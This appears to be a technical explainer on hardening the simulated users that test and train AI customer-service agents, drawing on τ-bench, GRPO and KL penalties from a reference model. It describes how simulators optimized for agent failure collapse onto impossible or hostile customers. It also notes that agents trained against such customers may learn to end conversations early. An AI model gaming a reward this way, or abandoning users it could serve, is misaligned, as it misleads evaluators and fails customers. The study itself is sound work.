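# Keeping simulated users realistic when they are trained to be difficult

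## Simulated users and why they are made difficult

A user simulator is a program that plays the human side of a conversation with an AI system. Today it is usually a large language model given a written description of a customer and what the customer wants. The AI system that serves the user is called the agent. It writes replies and can call tools, for example to look up an order or issue a refund. Developers run an agent against simulators to measure how often it succeeds before real customers use it, and to train it on its own successes and failures.

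User simulators are older than large language models. *A User Simulator for Task-Completion Dialogues* (2016) explained that reinforcement learning (explained below) can need too many conversations for a system to learn from scratch with real people. Researchers therefore used programs in place of real users. Most early simulators followed hand-written rules, with an agenda of requests and a set of facts to give when the system asked for them.

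### A return, from first message to score

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on tasks such as handling a store's returns, and later studies have reused it many times. The agent receives the store's written policy and a set of tools, which are its only access to the orders database. The simulator, which plays the customer, receives an instruction that the agent never sees. In one instruction, the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the store allows only the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves her more money, and she wants to be told both amounts. She is also in debt, sad and very brief.

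The simulator writes the first message. The agent answers or calls a tool, and the simulator replies to what the agent wrote until it produces a marker that ends the conversation. A program then compares the database with the state that correct handling would have left. For Mei Davis, the only correct change is the return of the bottle with a refund to her credit card, and the agent's messages must also contain the two sums. The score is 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. Yao and colleagues wrote each instruction so that the policy permits only one outcome, so this check works whatever course the conversation takes. They concede that the score misses some faults. For example, an agent that issues the return without asking the customer to confirm breaks the policy but may still get a 1.

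A simpler task, in which a customer wants to return one water bottle, is enough for most purposes. The agent has to get the order number, look up the order, check that the bottle was delivered, confirm the return with the customer and call the return tool. In this store only the customer knows the order number, so the agent can't proceed without it.

An agent can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next because the simulator words its messages differently each time. Yao and colleagues therefore also report pass^k, the chance that all of k attempts at a task succeed. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task has a pass^4 of about 66%.

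### How the agent learns from the score

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and receives a score, called the reward. Training then makes behavior that earned a high reward more probable. The policy is whatever determines the agent's next action given the conversation so far. For a language model, the policy is the model itself, which assigns probabilities to the next piece of text. The simulator, which supplies the user's turns, usually stays fixed while the agent is trained, as in *MIMESIS* (2026).

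Many of the recent systems use group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. The agent attempts the same task several times, and each attempt i, with reward r_i, gets an advantage relative to its group:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Say the returns agent has eight conversations about the same bottle and six succeed. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of +0.58 and each failure gets −1.73. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that training then shifts the agent toward the successful conversations and away from the failed ones. Because conversations are compared within the group, the developer doesn't need a second network to estimate how well an attempt is going. However, *Not Every User Says It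 All* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this assigns credit coarsely, since every turn of a conversation receives the same advantage, whether the agent used it to ask for a missing date or to repeat a failed search.

If all eight conversations succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The agent learns from a task only when some of its attempts succeed and others fail, which is one reason the user's difficulty matters.

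Suppose the store's real customers come in three kinds. The numbers are invented, for easy arithmetic.

| Customers | Share | Agent fails | Contribution to overall failure | Groups of eight with nothing to learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 80% | 10% | 8.0 points | 43% |
| Terse and withholding | 18% | 40% | 7.2 points | 2% |
| Hostile and self-contradicting | 2% | 90% | 1.8 points | 43% |
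| All | 100% | | 17.0 points | |

The last column is the chance that all eight independent conversations in a group with one kind of customer end the same way, which wastes the group. Almost half the groups with cooperative customers are wasted, because the agent already succeeds with them. Hostile customers waste just as many. Terse customers waste hardly any. They make up fewer than one in five customers but account for 42% of all failures, and the agent could learn the most per conversation from them.

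### Why a prompted model makes a soft user

The easiest way to get a simulated user is to tell an off-the-shelf assistant model to act as a customer. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) finds that work on training assistants with simulated users still relies mostly on such role-play. But developers train assistant models to be cooperative, complete and well organized, and those habits carry over into the role. When the model plays a customer returning a bottle, it tends to open with the order number, the item, the reason and the preferred refund in one paragraph. People reveal what they want bit by bit, partly because typing takes effort.

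Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, trained a model on the user side of real chats and had it bring coding and math problems to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. GPT-4o solved 57.4% of the problems with this trained user model and 74.6% when a prompted assistant played the user, even though the prompt asked for short messages, information spread over several turns and the occasional typo. They also found that better assistants made worse simulators, so stronger models may not make simulated users more realistic. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customers in τ-bench and likewise found that simulated customers were easier to serve.

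If the store's simulator produces only the first kind of customer, the measured failure rate is 10%, while the true rate is 17%. Such a simulator can do more damage in training, because an agent adapts to whatever user it gets. In *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems*, Shi, Qian and colleagues (2019) trained six restaurant-booking systems, each with a different simulator, and then tested each system with the other simulators. One system succeeded in 99% of conversations with its own simulator and in 30.5% with another. When people tried the same system and judged whether it had solved their problem, it scored 78%, with partial solutions counting half.

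### Three ways to harden a simulator

Hardening means changing a simulator so that the agent fails more often. The oldest way is to write difficult behavior by hand. In *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, Shim, Song and colleagues (2025) took four kinds of difficult behavior from marketing research and logs of real chats, and built a mechanism for each.

| Behavior | At the returns desk | How the simulator produces it | Average loss of success |
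|---|---|---|---|
| Unavailable service | Wants a courier to collect the bottle, which no tool can arrange | A language model adds three impossible requests to the customer's goal | 12% |
| Tangential talk | Wants to discuss a hiking trip | A remark drawn from a random personality joins the message; a complaint follows if the agent ignores it | 29% |
| Impatience | Insults, threatens or urges the agent on | Starts when the agent reports a failure or takes too long, more probably each time, and then persists | 11% |
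| Incomplete utterances | Writes "return bottle", or sends half a sentence | Rewrites messages in the clipped style of real chats, or cuts them off at random | 18% |

The losses are relative to a cooperative user and are averages over five models and two sets of tasks, τ-bench and the booking tasks of MultiWOZ. Shim and colleagues give the figure for tangential talk, and the other three are calculated the same way from their results. When the customer was angry, all five models apologized far more often, and the apologies used up the 30 steps allowed in each conversation.

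All four customers still deliver the information the task needs. A separate module tracks which facts have reached the agent, and if half a sentence gets lost, the simulator has to resend the missing part. Another model checks each finished conversation, and Shim and colleagues rerun any that left out something essential.

Training on conversations with difficult users like these can improve an agent. Shim and colleagues first trained a small model only on example conversations with cooperative users. It succeeded with 91.6% of cooperative users but only 61.2% of those who asked for unavailable services. After they added examples with all four behaviors, those rates rose to 93.5% and 85.7%.

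Whoever writes a list of difficult behaviors by hand has to guess in advance which ones will make the agent fail. *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) retested versions of the four behaviors on newer models. On MultiWOZ, sentence fragments left Gemini 3.8 Flash's pass^4 unchanged at about 92%, while emotional outbursts and tangents lowered it by six to eight points. Requests for unavailable services lowered it to 16%. On τ-bench's retail tasks, fragments did the most harm, cutting pass^4 from 32% to 14%. A behavior that severely harms one agent's performance on one task may be harmless elsewhere, and the writer of a fixed list can't know which behaviors will matter where.

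Search can replace guesswork in finding difficult personas. A persona is a set of instructions that fixes how the simulated customer behaves without changing what the customer wants. Sharma and colleagues and *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2026) both use a language model to read transcripts of the agent's conversations and rewrite the behavioral instructions. New conversations provide a score for each version, and the search keeps the versions with which the agent fails most for the next round. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) instead uses search to find personas that resemble people and cover a wide range of behavior.

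The third way is to train the user model with a reward for the agent's failure. In the simplest version, its reward is 1 minus the agent's. GRPO, which also trains the agent, then compares eight conversations in a group and makes the customer messages that led to a failed return more probable. *Stop Training Against Soft Users* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) alternates the two, updating the agent against the current user model and then the user model against the improved agent. The simulated customer therefore becomes more difficult as the agent improves, which is not possible with a fixed list.

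### What happens without restraint

If the simulator can choose how often to play each of the store's three kinds of customer, with shares c, t and h that add up to one, the agent's failure rate is 0.1c + 0.4t + 0.9h. This is highest when h is 1, so a simulator rewarded only for the agent's failures plays the hostile customer every time. The failure rate rises from 17% to 90%, but the agent is now trained only on hostile customers, who make up 2% of the clientele. Training no longer includes the terse customers, who cause four times as many failures in the real store as the hostile ones do.

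However, nothing restricts the simulator to these three kinds. A customer who asks for a return and never gives the order number makes the agent fail 100% of the time. This behavior gets the highest possible score, and it is easy to find because the simulator only has to leave something out. It is worthless as a test, because a perfect agent and a broken one get the same result. It is also worthless for training. All eight rewards in the group are zero, so all eight advantages are zero and the agent does not change.

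Under some rewards, training against a customer who cannot be served is worse than useless. Shi and colleagues gave their booking systems +1 for success, −1 for failure and −0.1 for every additional turn, and the systems could choose to say goodbye. Under such a reward, the shortest conversation with that customer scores highest, so the returns agent would learn to hang up early. It might then also hang up on a terse customer who would have given the number at the second request.

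Milder versions of this failure already occur. Xie and colleagues audited 872 conversations from τ-Trait, a benchmark in which testers set the simulated user's character traits. They found task-critical errors by the simulated user in 28% of the conversations, although nobody had optimized those users to cause failure. In the retest by Sharma and colleagues, the emotional retail customer produced a valid conversation on the first attempt 46% of the time with one agent, compared with 86% for the standard customer.

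Partial withholding also makes for poor training. Bao and colleagues replaced each sentence of the user's replies with "[inaudible]" at a fixed probability. At 40%, the success rate of a small agent trained with fully audible users fell from 53.9% to 41.2% on a successor of τ-bench. Training with the masked users brought no gain beyond noise under plain GRPO, and helped only with a finer method of assigning credit to single turns. Shim and colleagues may have had different results because their simulator always had to send missing facts again, though the two teams also trained their agents by different methods.

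Sharma and colleagues use a condition to separate the terse customer from the impossible one. For every task, they list the facts the agent needs, and they count a conversation as valid only if the user states or confirms each fact before the system supplies it. The terse customer meets this condition, and an agent that asks her twice does better than one that guesses. The customer without an order number fails it. The hostile customer can meet it by giving the number along with the insults, so a simulator rewarded only for failure will still play that customer every time.

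## What it means for a difficult user to be realistic

"Realistic" can mean at least three things. A behavior is possible if some person would do it. It is plausible in context if a person with this goal would do it after this particular reply from the agent. A population of simulated users is representative if its members show the behavior as often as real people do. The hostile customer's behavior in the example store is possible, because 2% of the store's real customers are like her. If her insults start after the agent has asked for the order number three times, they are also plausible in context. But a simulator that plays her in every conversation isn't representative.

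Probabilities let us distinguish possible, plausible and representative behavior precisely. P(b | g, h) is the probability that a real person with goal g does b after conversation h. Behavior b is possible if this probability is above zero for some goal and some conversation. It is plausible in context if the probability isn't negligible for the goal and conversation at hand. To be representative, b has to occur about as often across the whole population of simulated users as it does among real people.

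A simulator can match the overall frequencies of real behavior and still be implausible. Suppose the returns agent makes a mistake in one reply out of ten, and real customers complain after every mistake and at no other time. A simulator that complains at random in one message out of ten has the same complaint rate, but nine in ten of its complaints follow a correct reply. Ruling out such errors would require comparing the frequencies of whole conversations, and there are far too many possible conversations for that. Researchers instead compare summaries, such as the average length of a message or the share of polite messages, so they can miss errors in whatever those summaries leave out.

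### Properties that realism is easily confused with

Task integrity means the simulated user sticks to the assigned goal, the facts and the rules of the environment. Real customers misremember order numbers and change their minds, so a perfectly realistic simulated user could violate it. A simulator that recites its instructions word for word has perfect task integrity but doesn't sound like a real customer. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) therefore scores task integrity and realism separately, and accepts a conversation only if it covers the goal and sounds natural. On tasks with seven sub-goals, its simulator passed 12.6% of the time, while every earlier simulator passed less than 1% of the time.

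Rationality means acting in ways that serve one's goal, which people often fail to do. Sharma and colleagues check that the simulated user supplies the necessary facts, and have language models judge whether the user is natural, self-consistent, making progress, not too repetitive and oriented toward the goal. These checks are stricter than realism requires because they exclude customers who obstruct the conversation, and real stores have such customers. But they are also too lenient to ensure realism, since they don't limit how often the simulator plays each kind of customer.

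Diversity is how much the simulated users differ from one another. A simulator that plays each of the store's three kinds of customer a third of the time is as diverse as it can be, but it has almost 17 times as many hostile customers as it should. With this mix, the agent would fail in 47% of its conversations instead of 17%.

*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a simulator can misrepresent the user population. A simulator has low precision if it shows behaviors that real users rarely show, and low recall if it lacks behaviors that real users do show. A simulator trained to be difficult can easily have both faults, with too many hostile customers and hardly any cooperative ones.

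Mehri and colleagues measured how closely simulated users match real ones. They took 5,000 real conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing, and had 24 simulators pursue the same goals. A language model described how each user made requests, responded, gave background and wrote. An algorithm sorted these descriptions into 500 clusters, and the researchers compared how often real and simulated users fell into each one. Their symmetric measure of difference is zero for identical populations. On coding, two sets of real users differed by 0.028, while the closest simulator, Gemini 3.1 Pro, differed from real users by 0.246.

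The same work shows why natural wording is a separate property. When Mehri and colleagues compared the raw text of the conversations instead of the descriptions, all the simulators looked close to real users because they used similar words about similar topics. *MIMESIS*, which trains a simulator on 13 difficult behaviors, also measures more than wording. It scores each conversation on whether the behavior appears, comes at the right time, sounds natural and fits the task. For example, a customer who withholds a fact must have that fact.

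### Four hard cases

| Simulated user | Possible | Plausible in context | Representative |
|---|---|---|---|
| An abusive customer of a kind that makes up one in a thousand | Yes | Yes, if the conversation gives her a reason | Yes, if she appears once in a thousand conversations |
| A population of such customers only | Yes | Yes, one by one | No |
| A customer whose every sentence sounds human but who never reacts to mistakes | Each sentence is | No, once the mistakes add up | No |
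| A polite customer who lies about the order | Yes | Often | Depends on how many real customers lie |

Being rare is not a reason to exclude the abusive customer. A store that has a million conversations a year has a thousand with people like her. But a score that rewards typical behavior will rate her low, so a developer who uses it to filter simulated users may remove her along with those who behave as no real customer could.

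A developer can use a population made up only of abusive customers to measure how often the agent fails with them, as long as the developer reports the result as a failure rate for that group. If the developer also knows what share of real customers are abusive, they can weight the result by that share and include it in an overall estimate. The population badly misrepresents the store's customers as a whole, even though every member of it could exist.

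A simulated customer who never reacts to mistakes is harder to detect, because real people sometimes let mistakes pass and no single silence is implausible. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) used simulators of this kind to test other researchers' scoring methods. They instructed simulated users to approve websites, documents and other products despite errors or missing parts, then checked whether the scores went down. The best score from VISTA, one of the scoring suites, was instead higher for these users than for the unaltered ones in almost every comparison.

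A pleasant customer who overlooks mistakes can be very difficult for an agent handling returns. If the agent refunds the wrong item, a normal customer objects and the agent has a chance to fix it. If the customer instead thanks the agent and leaves, the mistake goes uncorrected and the agent fails. Training a simulator to make the agent fail could therefore produce a customer who is pleasant and overlooks everything.

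The polite liar tells the store that the bottle arrived broken, but according to her instructions she just doesn't want it. People do lie to get refunds, so she is a fair test if a developer writes the lie into her goal and works out how the agent should respond. If the simulator makes the lie up, the program still checks the database against the outcome that fits the original facts, and the agent may get a 0 for correctly handling what the customer said. However human she sounds, this is a breach of task integrity, the kind of error that Xie and colleagues counted in their audit.

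### The same customers, played by 451 people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* compares simulated customers with people on identical tasks. (Sim2Real is roboticists' term for the gap between simulation and reality.) Zhou, Sun and colleagues recruited 451 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid studies. The participants received τ-bench's customer instructions and chatted with an agent running on GPT-5.2. Three separate groups each covered the same 165 airline and retail tasks, for a total of 495 conversations. Then 31 language models played the same customers with the same agent.

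The User-Sim Index, or USI, sums up the comparison in a number from 0 to 100. It is the plain average of six scores.

| Score | What goes into it |
|---|---|
| Communication style | Words per message, messages of three words or fewer, politeness, dashes, bare acknowledgments, variation in length, repetition, slips into the agent's role |
| Information pattern | Share of all words in the first two messages, identifiers per message, words per message, length of the opening |
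| Clarification | Uncertainty, certainty, pushback, requests to explain, requests for information |
| Error reaction | Emotional words, accusations, changes of strategy |
| Outcome calibration | How far the agent's success rate with the simulator is from its rate with people |
| Evaluation | How far the simulator's ratings of the agent are from people's ratings |

The first four scores use the Sørensen–Dice coefficient. If a feature has the value M for the simulator and H for people, its score is

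Dice = 100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

which is 100 when the values are equal. For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's, so GPT-4o gets 48 for politeness. Only 1.0% of its messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's, which gives it a 7. Each of the four scores is the average over its features.

For outcome calibration, Zhou, Sun and colleagues sort the tasks into five levels of difficulty and take the difference between the two success rates at each level. They average the differences, weighting each level by its number of tasks, and subtract the average from 1. For evaluation, they average the differences between the simulator's ratings and people's ratings and subtract that average from 1. They multiply both scores by 100.

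Zhou, Sun and colleagues scored the groups of people against each other and got a USI of 92.7. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, even though it was one of the more capable models in the study. The user model that Naous and colleagues trained on real chats scored 62.0.

A simulator that ranks high on one measure of realism may rank low on another. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was closest to people on coding in the study by Mehri and colleagues, came 27th of 31 on the USI. HumanLM-opinion, a model trained to imitate people, came second in that coding comparison and last on the USI. The two studies use different tasks and features, and τ-bench's long instructions are difficult for small trained models to follow. A claim that a simulator is realistic therefore means little unless it specifies the task and the features measured.

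### An easy mode, but not because people are angrier

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people and in up to 77.8% of those with simulators. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models than with people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues call this an "easy mode" and attribute it to simulated customers who volunteer information and cooperate when the agent makes a mistake. In one task, a person who wanted to return an air purifier identified himself as "Daiki Johnson 80273" and took eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, in the same role, wrote full sentences, repeated the order number when confirming, and finished in three turns.

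Agents succeeded less often with each of the four models that others had specially trained to imitate users than with human users. Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following instructions. An agent can fail because the simulated customer is realistically terse or because it is confused about its role, and the success rate alone isn't enough to distinguish the two.

The study also concludes that simulators lack realistic frustration, but the evidence is mixed. People did use more accusatory language than the simulators. However, *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* used the same human conversations as its reference and found emotional words in 0.8% of people's messages and 10% of the default simulator's. By its figures, people were terse far more often than they were upset. A simulator trained to be difficult that mostly expresses anger would therefore be harder to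 deal with than the default one, but no more like these people. But the participants were paid to play a role and had no money at stake in the returns, so real customers may well be angrier.

Asking for realistic difficulty in the prompt did not work well either. Zhou, Sun and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, it became less polite and put less information into its opening messages, as intended. But the share of its messages that expressed uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and its emotional messages became rarer. Its USI fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

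Simulated and human customers also rate the agent differently. After each conversation, the participants answered eight questions about the agent, including whether it had completed the task, how human it seemed and whether they would use it again. GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations. Its average rating for how human the agent seemed was 1.11 points higher than the participants', on a scale that spans only two points. Its ratings were also higher for willingness to use the agent again, but slightly lower for task completion. A developer who relied on such a simulator for feedback would think the conversations were more pleasant than people found them.

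τ-bench's own score did not match people's judgments either. Participants considered the task done in 70.6% of the conversations that scored 0, and considered it failed or only partly done in 33% of those that scored 1. They couldn't compare the database with the correct one, so some may have been happy with a wrong refund, and τ-bench has known errors in its tasks. Still, this matters for hardening. A simulator whose reward is 1 minus the agent's score gets full credit for every conversation that scores 0, including the many that the customer would call a success.

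### Whether an average can register a rare customer

Suppose that one real customer in a thousand is abusive and makes accusations in 80% of her messages, while all other customers do so in 1% of theirs. The average rate is then 1.08%, compared with 1% for a simulator that never plays an abusive customer, which gives the simulator a Dice score of 96 for accusations. Accusations are one of three features in the error-reaction score, which is one of six scores in the USI, so leaving out the abusive customer lowers the USI by about 0.2 points. The human groups' own USI had a standard deviation of 1.1 points, so the drop is too small, for practical purposes, to show that she is missing.

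The index also doesn't measure how accusations are distributed among customers. If every simulated customer made them in 1.08% of messages, the score for this feature would be a perfect 100, though none of the customers would be abusive. A simulator that plays only abusive customers scores 3 on accusations, but that alone lowers the USI by just 5.4 points, slightly more than the 4.5-point gap between DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-5-mini. In practice, the simulator would lose more points because its customers would also differ from real people in other features.

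The human reference data can also miss rare kinds of difficult users. If one person in a thousand is abusive, there is a 64% chance that a random sample of 451 people contains none. Zhou, Sun and colleagues also kept only conversations that a GPT-5 judge accepted as responsible role-play. In a check against human labels, the judge wrongly rejected 6 of 40 good conversations, and it might be especially likely to reject those with unusually difficult participants.

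Zhou, Hsu and colleagues tested the behavioral part of the index by altering simulated users. One alteration made users stay critical even when the agent's work met their requirements, which is close to what careless hardening might produce. The test measures how often an unaltered population scores higher than an altered one, so 0.5 is chance. For this alteration, the result was 0.50 with a tenth of the users altered and 0.61 with all of them altered. Across five kinds of alteration, results ranged from 0.48 to 0.51 with a tenth altered and from 0.55 to 0.61 with all altered.

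A different measure compares how often users report a bug, refine a request or tell the agent to proceed. It separated the permanently critical population perfectly when every user was altered, but scored only 0.62 when a tenth were. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues propose this measure as part of their own alternative to the existing ones, and their users were building websites and games rather than returning bottles. Even this better measure gives a clear signal only once a large share of the population has gone wrong.

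Comparing whole distributions instead of averages solves part of the problem. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* calculates, for each of 19 features, how much of the human distribution the simulator reproduces, in both range and frequency. On average, the overlap was 79% for its evolved personas and 56% for the default simulator. This measure would detect a population in which everyone is slightly accusatory. But if the simulator leaves out a kind of customer who makes up one in a thousand, the overlap falls by at most a tenth of a percentage point. To check whether a rare kind of customer is realistic, a developer has to find real conversations with such customers and compare the simulated ones only with those.

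### What each restraint can enforce

The restraints in use do not all enforce the same kind of realism.

| Restraint | Possible | Plausible in context | Representative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for leaving a reference model trained on real users | Yes, as far as the reference model is right | Yes, because it compares the next message given the conversation so far | Partly, since a strong reward for difficulty still shifts the frequencies |
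| Discriminator that scores single conversations | Yes | Only if it also reads the agent's replies | Only if the developer keeps retraining it on the simulator's new output |
| Language model as judge of human likeness | Yes | Yes, if it reads the whole conversation | No |
| Goals and facts from logs | For goals | No | For goals, not for behavior |
| Comparison of whole populations | No guarantee for a single user | No, unless it measures reactions | Yes, for the features it measures |

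Methods differ in whether they check that a difficult message fits the conversation. The discriminator in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* uses only features of the user's messages, so it cannot distinguish a complaint that follows a mistake from one that follows a correct answer. The judge in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) is instructed to look for blunt challenges that do not follow from the exchange, so it directly checks plausibility in context.

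*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* also scores how well its personas cover the range of human behavior. It measures the distance from each real user to the nearest persona and from each persona to the nearest real user. The score penalizes personas that are far from any real user and real users who are far from any persona, but it does not account for how many personas cluster around the same user. Nine hostile personas close to one hostile user can score as well as nine spread across the user population, as long as other personas cover the remaining users.

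The difference between a realistic conversation and a realistic population of users matters most when a simulator is trained to be difficult, because that training pushes it to play the hostile customer far too often. Judging conversations one at a time will not reveal this, so the constraint that keeps the simulator realistic has to apply to its probabilities or to the population as a whole.

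## Penalizing distance from a reference model

One way to constrain the simulator's probabilities is to compare them with those of a reference model, a frozen language model that already resembles real users. During hardening, the developer subtracts a penalty from the simulator's reward, and the penalty grows as the simulator departs from the reference model. Developers of chat assistants use the same penalty when they train a model on a learned score of what people prefer. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) explains that the penalty is mainly meant to limit the damage from errors in that score. A reward for the agent's failures also has an error, because the simulator can earn it by playing impossible customers as well as realistic ones.

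### The divergence and the objective

The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the same possibilities x, it is

D_KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log( P(x) / Q(x) )

with the natural logarithm. It is zero when the distributions are equal and positive otherwise. If the example store's simulator plays hostile customers 4% of the time instead of 2%, and scales the other two kinds down evenly, its divergence from the real population is 0.008. If it plays only hostile customers, they are 50 times as common as in reality, and the divergence is log 50, or about 3.9.

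Let p(x) be the probability that the simulator behaves in way x, q(x) the probability under the reference model, and f(x) the chance that the agent then fails. Training maximizes

J(p) = Σ p(x) f(x) − β Σ p(x) log( p(x) / q(x) )

The first sum is the expected failure rate, and the second is the KL divergence from the reference model. The coefficient β sets the penalty per unit of divergence. At β = 0.1, a change that adds one unit of divergence improves the objective only if it raises the failure rate by more than ten percentage points.

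Without the penalty, a simulated user earns the most reward by repeating whichever behavior makes the agent fail most. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call this distribution collapse and point out that even a perfect reward wouldn't prevent it, because maximizing reward alone doesn't require a model to preserve variety.

### The optimum is a reweighted reference

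With the penalty, the optimum has an exact form. Since f(x) equals β log exp(f(x)/β), the two sums in the objective can be combined:

J(p) = −β Σ p(x) log( p(x) / [q(x) exp(f(x)/β)] )

The terms q(x) exp(f(x)/β) don't add up to one, so they aren't probabilities. Dividing them by their sum, Z, gives a proper distribution:

p*(x) = q(x) exp(f(x)/β) / Z

Rewriting the objective with p* gives

J(p) = β log Z − β D_KL(p‖p*)

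Z doesn't depend on the simulator, so training can only affect the last term. That term is zero when p equals p* and lowers the objective otherwise. The best simulator is therefore p*, which is the reference model with each behavior's probability multiplied by exp(f(x)/β) and the results rescaled to sum to 1.

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for whole sequences of states and actions. In a conversation, however, the simulator chooses only its own messages, so the optimal simulator reweights each message by the value of continuing from there, averaged over the agent's possible replies. This complication doesn't arise in the store example because the simulator only chooses a kind of customer at the start.

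Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian inference, which updates a prior belief in light of evidence. The reference model is the prior, and exp(f(x)/β) is the evidence. In the store, this means inferring what a customer is probably like, given that she caused the agent trouble. A smaller β gives the trouble more weight.

A developer can also get this distribution without training a simulator, by drawing customers from the reference model and keeping each one with probability exp((f(x) − 1)/β). Korbak and colleagues mention filtering as the simplest alternative to training. At β = 0.5, this filter keeps 82% of hostile customers, 30% of terse ones and 17% of cooperative ones, or about one in five overall. At β = 0.1, it keeps about one in 130. Filtering therefore requires many more draws under strong pressure, as well as an estimate of how often the agent fails with each customer.

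### What the penalty does to the store's customers

Suppose the reference model reproduces the store's population exactly. At β = 0.5, the three weights are 0.8 × exp(0.2) = 0.98 for cooperative customers, 0.18 × exp(0.8) = 0.40 for terse ones and 0.02 × exp(1.8) = 0.12 for hostile ones. Dividing each by their sum, 1.50, gives the second row of the table.

| β | Cooperative | Terse and withholding | Hostile | Agent fails | KL divergence |
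|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 80% | 18% | 2% | 17% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 65% | 27% | 8% | 24% | 0.09 |
| 0.2 | 30% | 30% | 40% | 51% | 1.07 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 6% | 93% | 86% | 3.46 |
| No penalty | 0% | 0% | 100% | 90% | 3.91 |

At β = 0.5, the simulator is more difficult but still plays mostly ordinary customers. However, hostile customers are already four times as common as they should be, which is hard to guess from a divergence of 0.09. At β = 0.1, the penalty makes little difference.

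No value of β makes terse customers the majority, although the agent could learn the most from them. Their share peaks at about 32%, near β = 0.25, and hostile customers replace them as β decreases further. The penalty controls only how far the simulator moves toward hostile customers.

A developer can correct for the changed mix when estimating the overall failure rate by weighting each conversation by q(x)/p(x). This turns the 24% at β = 0.5 back into 17%. In long conversations, these ratios can vary so much that the estimate becomes unreliable.

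The values of β in the table don't carry over directly to GRPO, which divides rewards by their standard deviation within a group. If the standard deviation is 0.43, as in a group with six successes and two failures, a β of 0.1 in GRPO is equivalent to 0.043 in the formula. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* uses a weight of 0.001, which is small with or without this adjustment, but it rewarded its simulator for naturalness and covering the goal, not for difficulty.

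### A customer no agent can serve

The example can also include the customer who never gives her order number. If the reference model plays her with probability 0.0001 and the agent always fails with her, she makes up 0.05% of the optimal simulator's customers at β = 0.5 and 1.2% at β = 0.1. Her share rises to 43% at β = 0.02 and 99% at β = 0.01.

Replacing a hostile customer with the impossible one raises the failure rate by 0.1 and the divergence by log(0.02/0.0001), or 5.3. The switch therefore increases the penalized reward when β is below 0.1/5.3, or about 0.019.

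Language models give almost every text some probability, so the reference model is unlikely to give the impossible customer a probability of zero, which would keep her from appearing at any β. In any single message, she is quite likely to withhold her order number. If the reference model's customer ignores 30% of requests for it, no matter how many times the agent has already asked, she ignores eight in a row with a probability of about 0.00007.

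Because f(x) lies between 0 and 1, the penalty ensures that the optimal simulator can't make any behavior more than exp(1/β) times as likely as it is under the reference model. This limit is about 7 at β = 0.5 and 22,000 at β = 0.1.

### Choosing the reference model

The most convenient reference model is a frozen copy of the prompted assistant that the developer started with, but the penalty then pulls the simulator back toward the assistant's tendency to play easy customers. Suppose the assistant plays cooperative customers 98% of the time, terse ones 1.9% and hostile ones 0.1%. Hardening the simulator at β = 0.5 raises the agent's failure rate only from 10.7% to 11.4%, so the simulator is still easier than the store's real customers.

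Lowering β to 0.19 raises the failure rate to the real 17%, but the difficulty comes from the wrong mix of customers. Of the simulated customers, 6% are now hostile and only 8% are terse, compared with 2% and 18% of real customers.

A model fine-tuned on real users' messages is a better starting point than a prompted assistant. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, the best prompted assistant, GPT-5.6-Sol, got past at least one of three automatic detectors in only 10.2% of its conversations, and most of the fine-tuned simulators did much better. Liu and colleagues penalize their resisting simulated user for drifting from a model trained on human dialogues.

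Human reference models have worked well in games. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) had programs search for good moves and penalized them for departing from a model that imitates people. In chess and Go, the programs played better than the imitation model and predicted human moves more accurately. In a version of the board game Diplomacy without messages, they played much better than the imitation model and predicted human moves equally well. But human players are trying to win, so a reward for winning can correct an imitation model that plays worse than people do. Customers aren't usually trying to make the agent fail, so there is less reason to expect that rewarding a simulated customer for the agent's failures will make it more human.

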